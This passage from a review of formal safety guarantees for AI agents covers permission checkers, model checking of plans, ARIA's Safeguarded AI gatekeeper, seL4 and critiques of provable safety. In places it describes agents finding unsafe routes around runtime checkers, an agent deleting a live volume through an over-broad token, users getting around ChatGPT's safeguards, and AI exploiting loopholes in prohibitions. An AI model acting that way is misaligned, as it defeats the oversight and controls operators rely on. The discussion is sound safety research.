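Sterling's system lets agents propose changes but not make them. Suppose two agents share a budget of $100,000, and one proposes spending $45,000 and the other $60,000. Either purchase fits the budget, but together they exceed it by $5,000. A single component of the system receives both proposals and accepts a change only if every rule would still hold afterwards. Sterling proves that the rules hold whatever the agents propose. For a database, one rule might be that a recent backup always exists.

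Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, add a check to CaMeL that happens before any tool runs. Their software turns the whole plan into a diagram of possible states and uses a model checker to search it for violations. A company could require, for example,

Always(delete volume ⇒ backup already made).

If a path through the plan reaches the deletion without a backup, the checker returns that path and the privileged model tries to repair the plan. The diagram lets each loop run any number of times, so the checker may reject a safe plan.

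*Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) deals with permissions that an agent uses up. Suppose an agent may delete file B once and file A once, and the system looks through these permissions in that order. Somebody then widens the first permission to cover either file. If the agent deletes A first, it uses up the wider permission, so it can no longer delete B but can delete A again, which nobody intended. Agenra's checking program, written in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies proofs, tries to certify that a change keeps every legitimate sequence of actions working. Of 51 changes that the researchers wrote as tests, it certified all 21 harmless ones and none of the 30 that broke something. A certified change can still be unsafe, because allowing an extra deletion also keeps every old sequence working.

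*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) has the system check an action at the moment it takes effect, when an earlier permission may no longer be valid. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a logic program to test each action against fixed rules.

| Work | What still has to be true |
|---|---|
| Sterling | The rules express the real policy, the surrounding software works, and a person with authority doesn't override them wrongly |
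| Nikolaou and colleagues | The diagram matches the plan, and the formula matches what people meant |
| Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues | Tools do only what they declare, calls happen one at a time, and labels are correct |
| *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* | Whoever issues permissions is honest, and the approval service keeps correct records |
| Wu and colleagues | The agent cannot bypass the checker or alter its rules |

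These assumptions are reasonable, and a company can check some of them with ordinary engineering, but several would not have held at PocketOS. Crane thought the token could only manage domains, so a label based on his understanding would have been wrong. A checker on the agent's usual tools would not have helped if the agent could also reach Railway directly. Agenra checks that someone approved an action, but not whether approving it was a good decision.

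*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong et al., 2026) argues that no single check can be enough, because the necessary information arrives at different times. A checker can tell from the request whether the user wants a deletion, but it has to inspect the system to find out whether the volume is live. The paper proposes three layers, each of which guarantees a different kind of safety with some probability. If each guarantee holds 99% of the time, all three hold together at least 97% of the time, even if their failures are related. That is still far too low for an agent that handles live data every day.

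### Where these methods break down

In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies that specify, verify or enforce safe behaviour in agents. They consider specification the bottleneck. On one benchmark, when language models translated ordinary instructions into a formal planning language, only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. A valid proof based on a wrong translation proves something other than what was intended. Bloomfield and Rushby found a similar weakness in the requirements for aircraft software.

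Checking actions as they happen is the most mature approach. In one study of household agents, it reduced unsafe actions by 65%, but its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. In another study, of agents that carry out transactions, blocking 94% of unsafe actions still left fewer than 5% of tasks both safe and correct in most settings. The agents kept finding other unsafe routes to the goal. Dantas and colleagues call this the *verifier tax*.

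That finding comes from a single study, and the survey rates the certainty of seven of its nine main conclusions as "Very Low", the lowest grade. One reviewer did the original screening, though three authors later checked it. The exact percentages will probably change. Still, the verifier tax fits what happened at Railway, where the website's delay made no difference because the API had none. It suggests putting the barrier where every route has to pass, such as in the storage system.

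### Whether agents need broad access

People find agents useful because they can do many jobs without someone setting permissions for each one. An agent that can do only what its owner foresaw may be little better than a script. Narrow access also takes work to maintain, and Agenra's example shows how easily a small change to permissions can go wrong.

The objection is a strong one against fixing the whole plan in advance. Even the strongest models in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests completed noticeably fewer tasks with CaMeL than without it, and most programmers would probably not accept such a drop for routine work on a test system.

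Removing an agent's ability to delete data permanently has small drawbacks compared with a weekend of reconstructing bookings by hand. With a 48-hour delay on permanent deletion, an agent can still create, change and delete volumes, and the company pays for two more days of storage. Some deletions must be immediate, such as when a customer has a legal right to have data erased quickly, but a person with a separate key can handle these. Automated scripts that relied on immediate deletion may also need changes.

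Companies can also grant broad access to read and build while restricting only the actions they could not undo. However, an agent that can read everything and send messages can leak everything, and no delay will help. Reading is much less dangerous if the agent has no way to send data outside the company.

Small companies are unlikely to work this out themselves. Crane's business had a specialised product to run, and he thought he had created a token for managing domains. Abdelwahab admits that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work needed. A hosting company can make the narrow token and the delay the defaults, so that customers have to ask for the more dangerous options.

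## Proposals for AI with mathematical safety guarantees

The proofs in the previous section concern the software around a language model. Some researchers want to go much further and prove that an AI system will not cause certain kinds of harm in the outside world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), written by 17 researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, describes the general approach.

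They argue that tests can reveal failures but cannot rule them out. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. They also note that about 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but the rate fell below 0.4% per decade as engineers came to understand bridges better. The comparison is a little generous, because bridge designers can measure many loads and add large margins for what they can't measure.

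### A world model, a specification and a verifier

A guaranteed safe system in this sense needs three parts:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings
- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects
- a *verifier*, which shows that the AI meets the specification in the model, either with a proof or with a limit on the probability of failure.

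In the formal definition used earlier, the world model determines Reach(f), the set of states the system can reach, and the specification determines U, the set of unsafe states. The verifier shows that no state is in both sets.

A world model can express uncertainty by giving probabilities where there is good evidence and listing possibilities where there isn't, in which case the guarantee has to hold for all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend listing possibilities for human behaviour, which nobody can model both accurately and transparently. For example, a car's model could assume that a pedestrian may move in any direction at up to 3 m/s. Two seconds from now she could be anywhere within 6 metres, and a car that stays out of that circle will not hit her, whatever she does. But after five seconds the circle has a radius of 15 metres and covers most roads, so a model this cautious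 is useful only over short periods.

The researchers grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Part | Lowest grade | Some middle grades | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data | A trained black-box simulator (1); cause-and-effect models that experts have fully audited (3) | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
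| Specification (0–7) | None | Ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets (2); hand-written formal rules for a few properties (3) | Everything that humans might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | Standard tests (2); a search that would cover every input if it ran forever (6) | A proven limit on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to check |

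They count only the top three grades of verifier as strong. The weakest part limits the guarantee, because even a flawless proof about a black-box simulator applies only to the simulator. The highest grade of specification seems out of reach, but a system with a narrow job does not need it.

### From a model of the grid to an approved command

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, proposed a workflow called a *gatekeeper* for the UK research funding agency ARIA. One suggested use is balancing an electricity grid. With invented details, it might work like this:

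1. Engineers and an AI assistant write a mathematical model of the grid, including its power stations, its lines, the range of possible demand and the ways equipment can fail. People audit the model.
2. They write a specification, such as "the probability of a blackout in the next hour is below one in a million".
3. A training process turns a general AI model into a specialised controller that is easier to verify.
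4. Another AI model searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification, and produces a *certificate* containing the evidence.
5. A small program checks the certificate. If the proof fails, the program can return a counterexample for use in further training.
6. People decide whether to put the controller into service.
7. The controller proposes a command, such as moving 50 megawatts of output from one station to another. A fast version of the verifier checks the command and lets it through.
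8. If a later command fails the check, a backup controller takes over. It runs the grid less efficiently, but its guarantee holds in a wider range of conditions.

The certificate lets people use an AI they don't trust. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 works. Similarly, the AI that finds the proof could be unreliable or even hostile, because the checker rejects false proofs from any source.

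The last two steps resemble the Simplex architecture, in which a guard switches to a simple backup. The trusted part is much larger here than on the F-16 and includes the checker, the backup, the sensors and the whole model of the grid. An AI assistant helped write that model, and no checker can confirm that the model matches the real grid, so the human audit in the first step matters more than any other check.

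### The seL4 kernel

The best precedent for such a proof is seL4, a small operating-system *kernel*. A kernel controls which programs can use the processor and memory, so a bug in it can give an attacker control of the whole machine. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a computer-checked proof that seL4's C code does only what its specification allows, whatever the programs running on it do. This rules out classes of bugs such as writing past the end of a block of memory. Later proofs showed that the kernel stops programs from reading or changing each other's data without permission.

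Verifying 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for research proposals. At that rate, a million lines would take about 2,900 person-years, and in practice the effort has grown faster than program size.

DARPA, the US defence research agency, used seL4 and other verified software in vehicles, including a manned helicopter, and expert attackers failed to break it. The attackers were looking for weaknesses, so their failure is better evidence of security than the same number of hours of ordinary use.

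The original proof assumed that the compiler translated the C code correctly, that the hardware behaved as its manual described, and that a small amount of startup and assembly code was correct. Researchers later extended the proof to the compiled code on some processors, but it still depended on the hardware behaving as described. For example, repeatedly accessing one row of a memory chip can flip bits in the next row, and no proof about the C code prevents this. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their hardware.

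The proof that programs cannot read each other's data also leaves out timing. Two programs that share a processor also share its cache, a small, fast memory. One program can learn something about what the other is doing by measuring how long its own memory accesses take, even if the kernel never passes data between them. In the terms used earlier, F includes any call a program makes to the kernel, but not timing leaks or a memory chip whose contents change on their own.

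ARIA wants to extend proofs through the compiled code to the hardware, so that attackers have fewer unverified layers to exploit. One obstacle is that manufacturers usually describe a processor's instructions in hundreds of pages of ordinary prose, and people discover the ambiguities when two chips behave differently.

### ARIA's change of direction

ARIA committed £59m to its Safeguarded AI programme. The original plan was to show an AI system doing valuable work in the physical world behind a gatekeeper. A successful demonstration was supposed to help persuade governments and companies to use the most powerful AI only behind such gatekeepers.

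In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the programme's machine-learning strand, for which it had set aside £18m. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than he expected. He thought they would soon have most of the abilities the strand was meant to develop. ARIA moved the £18m to tools for modelling and verification. It then dropped a planned funding round for physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, according to its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*. Nora Ammann replaced Dalrymple, who became an adviser.

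In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's new plan of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. This is a bigger setback than the cancelled research. Better general models make proofs easier for everyone to produce, but without an agreement, a gatekeeper protects the public only from systems whose owners choose to use one.

ARIA's £20m cybersecurity call offers three to six teams about £3m each to build verified software in eight-week cycles. In each cycle, a team spends six weeks building a component and proving its key security properties. An independent team, which can see all the work, then attacks the component for a week, and the builders spend the last week learning from the results. ARIA includes the attackers because a specification may be incomplete or rest on assumptions that don't hold in practice.

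ARIA planned to start the first projects in September 2026. In early December, its *Safeguarded AI* funding page still said that ARIA would announce the successful teams "in the coming months". The results so far are mostly groundwork. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, mathematicians are designing a common language for models, specifications and certificates. Another team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. ARIA does not yet report any grid or factory running behind a gatekeeper.

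Cybersecurity suits these methods because engineers designed the systems that the methods have to model. ARIA limits its claim to attacks that consist of "sending bits through wires", which excludes tricking employees and tampering with suppliers. It estimates that the attacks it covers account for 30–40% of the cost of cybercrime, so even perfect proofs would not prevent most of that cost.

### Whether anyone can model an open world

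Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024) that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, a prover would need data about the starting conditions that nobody could collect accurately enough. Dickson adds that engineers have known about these limits for decades.

The objection is strongest in biology. Dalrymple and colleagues give one example of an AI that decides whether a DNA sequence is safe to make, using a model of how molecules cause disease. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that modelling biology to this standard would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Scientists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does, and the model would also require quantum chemistry.

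Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest a much narrower guarantee that would avoid the problem, in which DNA synthesisers provably cannot make certain known pathogens. This involves comparing sequences with a list and requires almost no knowledge of biology. The machine could still make a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list, but people would know exactly what the guarantee covered.

One of their two general replies is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This is right, and although stating an assumption does not make it more likely to be true, it does let others challenge it. For example, AECL's fault tree for the Therac-25 left out software errors, and a regulator who read it could have objected.

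The other reply is that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans must predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. I find this less convincing because a dangerous plan needs only one route that works, whereas a guarantee has to cover every route. The AI's knowledge might also be stored in a neural network that nobody can audit.

### Harms that nobody can define

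Even with a perfect model, somebody has to specify what counts as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and what happens next. Designers could instead forbid advice the chatbot believes is harmful, but then they need a reliable way to learn what it believes. A measurable substitute, such as the number of complaints, may match real harm in ordinary use but stop matching it once a capable system tries to keep the number low.

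Steven Byrnes, who worked as a physicist at an engineering firm before turning to AI safety, develops this objection in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*. His colleagues at the firm built a sensor for a spacecraft that flew into the sun's outer atmosphere, where they could not test it beforehand. The sensor worked the first time. They knew exactly what it had to measure and in what conditions, and they had a detailed model of how each part affected the result. Their tests produced large amounts of data to compare with the model, as Argonne's did at EBR-II.

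Byrnes then imagines an AI that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. In 1994 nobody could have written a specification for a cloud computing business, because the idea did not exist yet. The AI would be valuable because it could do things that nobody could specify in advance.

One answer is to specify only what the AI must not do, such as break the law. Leveson recommends a similar approach for other dangerous systems, in which engineers start from the outcomes they want to prevent. Byrnes replies that a clever AI would find loopholes in any list of prohibitions. An AI that reliably followed the spirit of the list would need only one prohibition, "Don't do bad things", but nobody knows how to build an AI that reliably obeys it.

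This argument is strong against a general specification for an AI that runs a company, but weaker against a specification for one of the AI's powers. A rule that nothing can permanently delete a database within 48 hours has few loopholes if the storage system enforces it, and does not depend on understanding the company's business. A reader of the post made the related point that engineers could aim for very high reliability on narrow tasks without solving every problem of society. Byrnes compared this to designing a car for a warm, dry indoor track when people will drive it fast in cold rain.

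The comparison is fair if companies use narrow guarantees to justify giving an AI broad freedom. Otherwise, a partial guarantee is worth having for the harm it covers. Byrnes calls the engineers' methods the bare minimum for an AI that could take irreversible control, but nobody yet knows how to apply them to such an AI.

### When the model is wrong

A proof says nothing about what happens once the world departs from the model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to see how quickly this can matter. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a guarantee proved for n steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least

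(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If a system takes one step per second and ε is one in 100,000, the guarantee holds for an hour with a probability of at least 96%, but for a day the lower bound falls to 42%.

The researchers therefore suggest approving a system for a limited time, then shutting it down or switching it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. Short approval periods also make the proofs easier. But they reduce the total risk only if somebody corrects the model between approvals, because the risk from twenty-four approvals with the same faulty model adds up to the same 42%.

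They also want a monitor to compare observations with the model while the system runs, and a trustworthy backup to take over if they don't match. This would have worked at Fort Totten, where a train vanished from the track circuits almost 50 seconds before the collision. It works less well if the accident is the first sign of an error. For the braking vehicle in an earlier example, the first evidence that the ground was wet might come only when it braked. A backup also can't recall a message that an AI has already sent. The backup needs its own guarantee, which should depend on fewer assumptions than the main controller's.

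An online argument about self-driving cars shows how easily people can overstate a proof. A supporter of provable safety wrote that cars following the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety would have accidents only if their sensors were wrong. A critic replied that the road might be too slippery for the assumed braking, the software might misread the road layout, and real pedestrians don't follow the rules. The supporter then made the much weaker claim that such cars would cause accidents only if their sensors were wrong. He also accepted another participant's phrase, provable safety "modulo assumptions", meaning that the proof holds only if the listed assumptions do. Researchers could then measure their progress by how much they shorten the list.

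Another critic expected any provable guard to be either so strict that the car could hardly drive or so loose that nobody could prove the permitted actions safe. The supporter replied that most of the rules amount to limits on speed and distance, which simple code can check. The reply seems right for those rules, and the F-16's guard works similarly. But the reply doesn't cover a rule such as stopping for school buses, because the guard would first have to recognise the bus.

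### Proofs written by AI

Writing proofs used to take so much work that this alone was reason to doubt guarantees could cover anything large. That is changing because AI can now do much of the search for proofs. Ammann notes in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad by writing proofs in Lean. Existing proof software was designed for people, and in the plan of May 2026, Ammann wants to rebuild it so that many AI agents can work in parallel on proofs that may be several orders of magnitude larger than earlier ones.

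AI is also getting better at proofs about software. ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark in which general-purpose models had to write programs for 12,504 formal specifications and prove the programs correct. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44% in a version of Rust, and 27% in Lean. Those models are now more than a year old. Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* describes how a team used general-purpose AI in 2026 to rewrite the widely used compression library zlib in Lean. The team proved that compressing a file and then decompressing it always returns the original.

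The zlib proof also shows that AI provers do not solve the problem of writing a complete specification. A program that returned every file uncompressed would satisfy the same theorem. The theorem also does not cover damaged or malicious files that the library did not compress itself. If those cases matter, somebody has to notice them and add them to the specification. Similarly, a firewall that blocks all traffic would satisfy a specification that only requires keeping attackers out.

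Nobody has an agreed statement of what it would mean for an AI to run a power grid safely, let alone a company, whereas an olympiad problem can be stated precisely in a few lines. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, and wants tools that help people audit both. Trust also depends on the proof checker. A bug that no human mathematician would stumble on may matter a great deal once AI models are submitting millions of proofs, so *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* suggests verifying proof checkers themselves.

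Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest using AI to find cases that two proposed specifications treat differently. Suppose one rule lets an agent delete a volume if a backup exists, and another also requires that somebody has successfully restored the backup. An AI could point out that a corrupted backup satisfies the first rule but not the second. The engineers would still have to decide which rule they wanted and watch for cases the AI had missed or left out.
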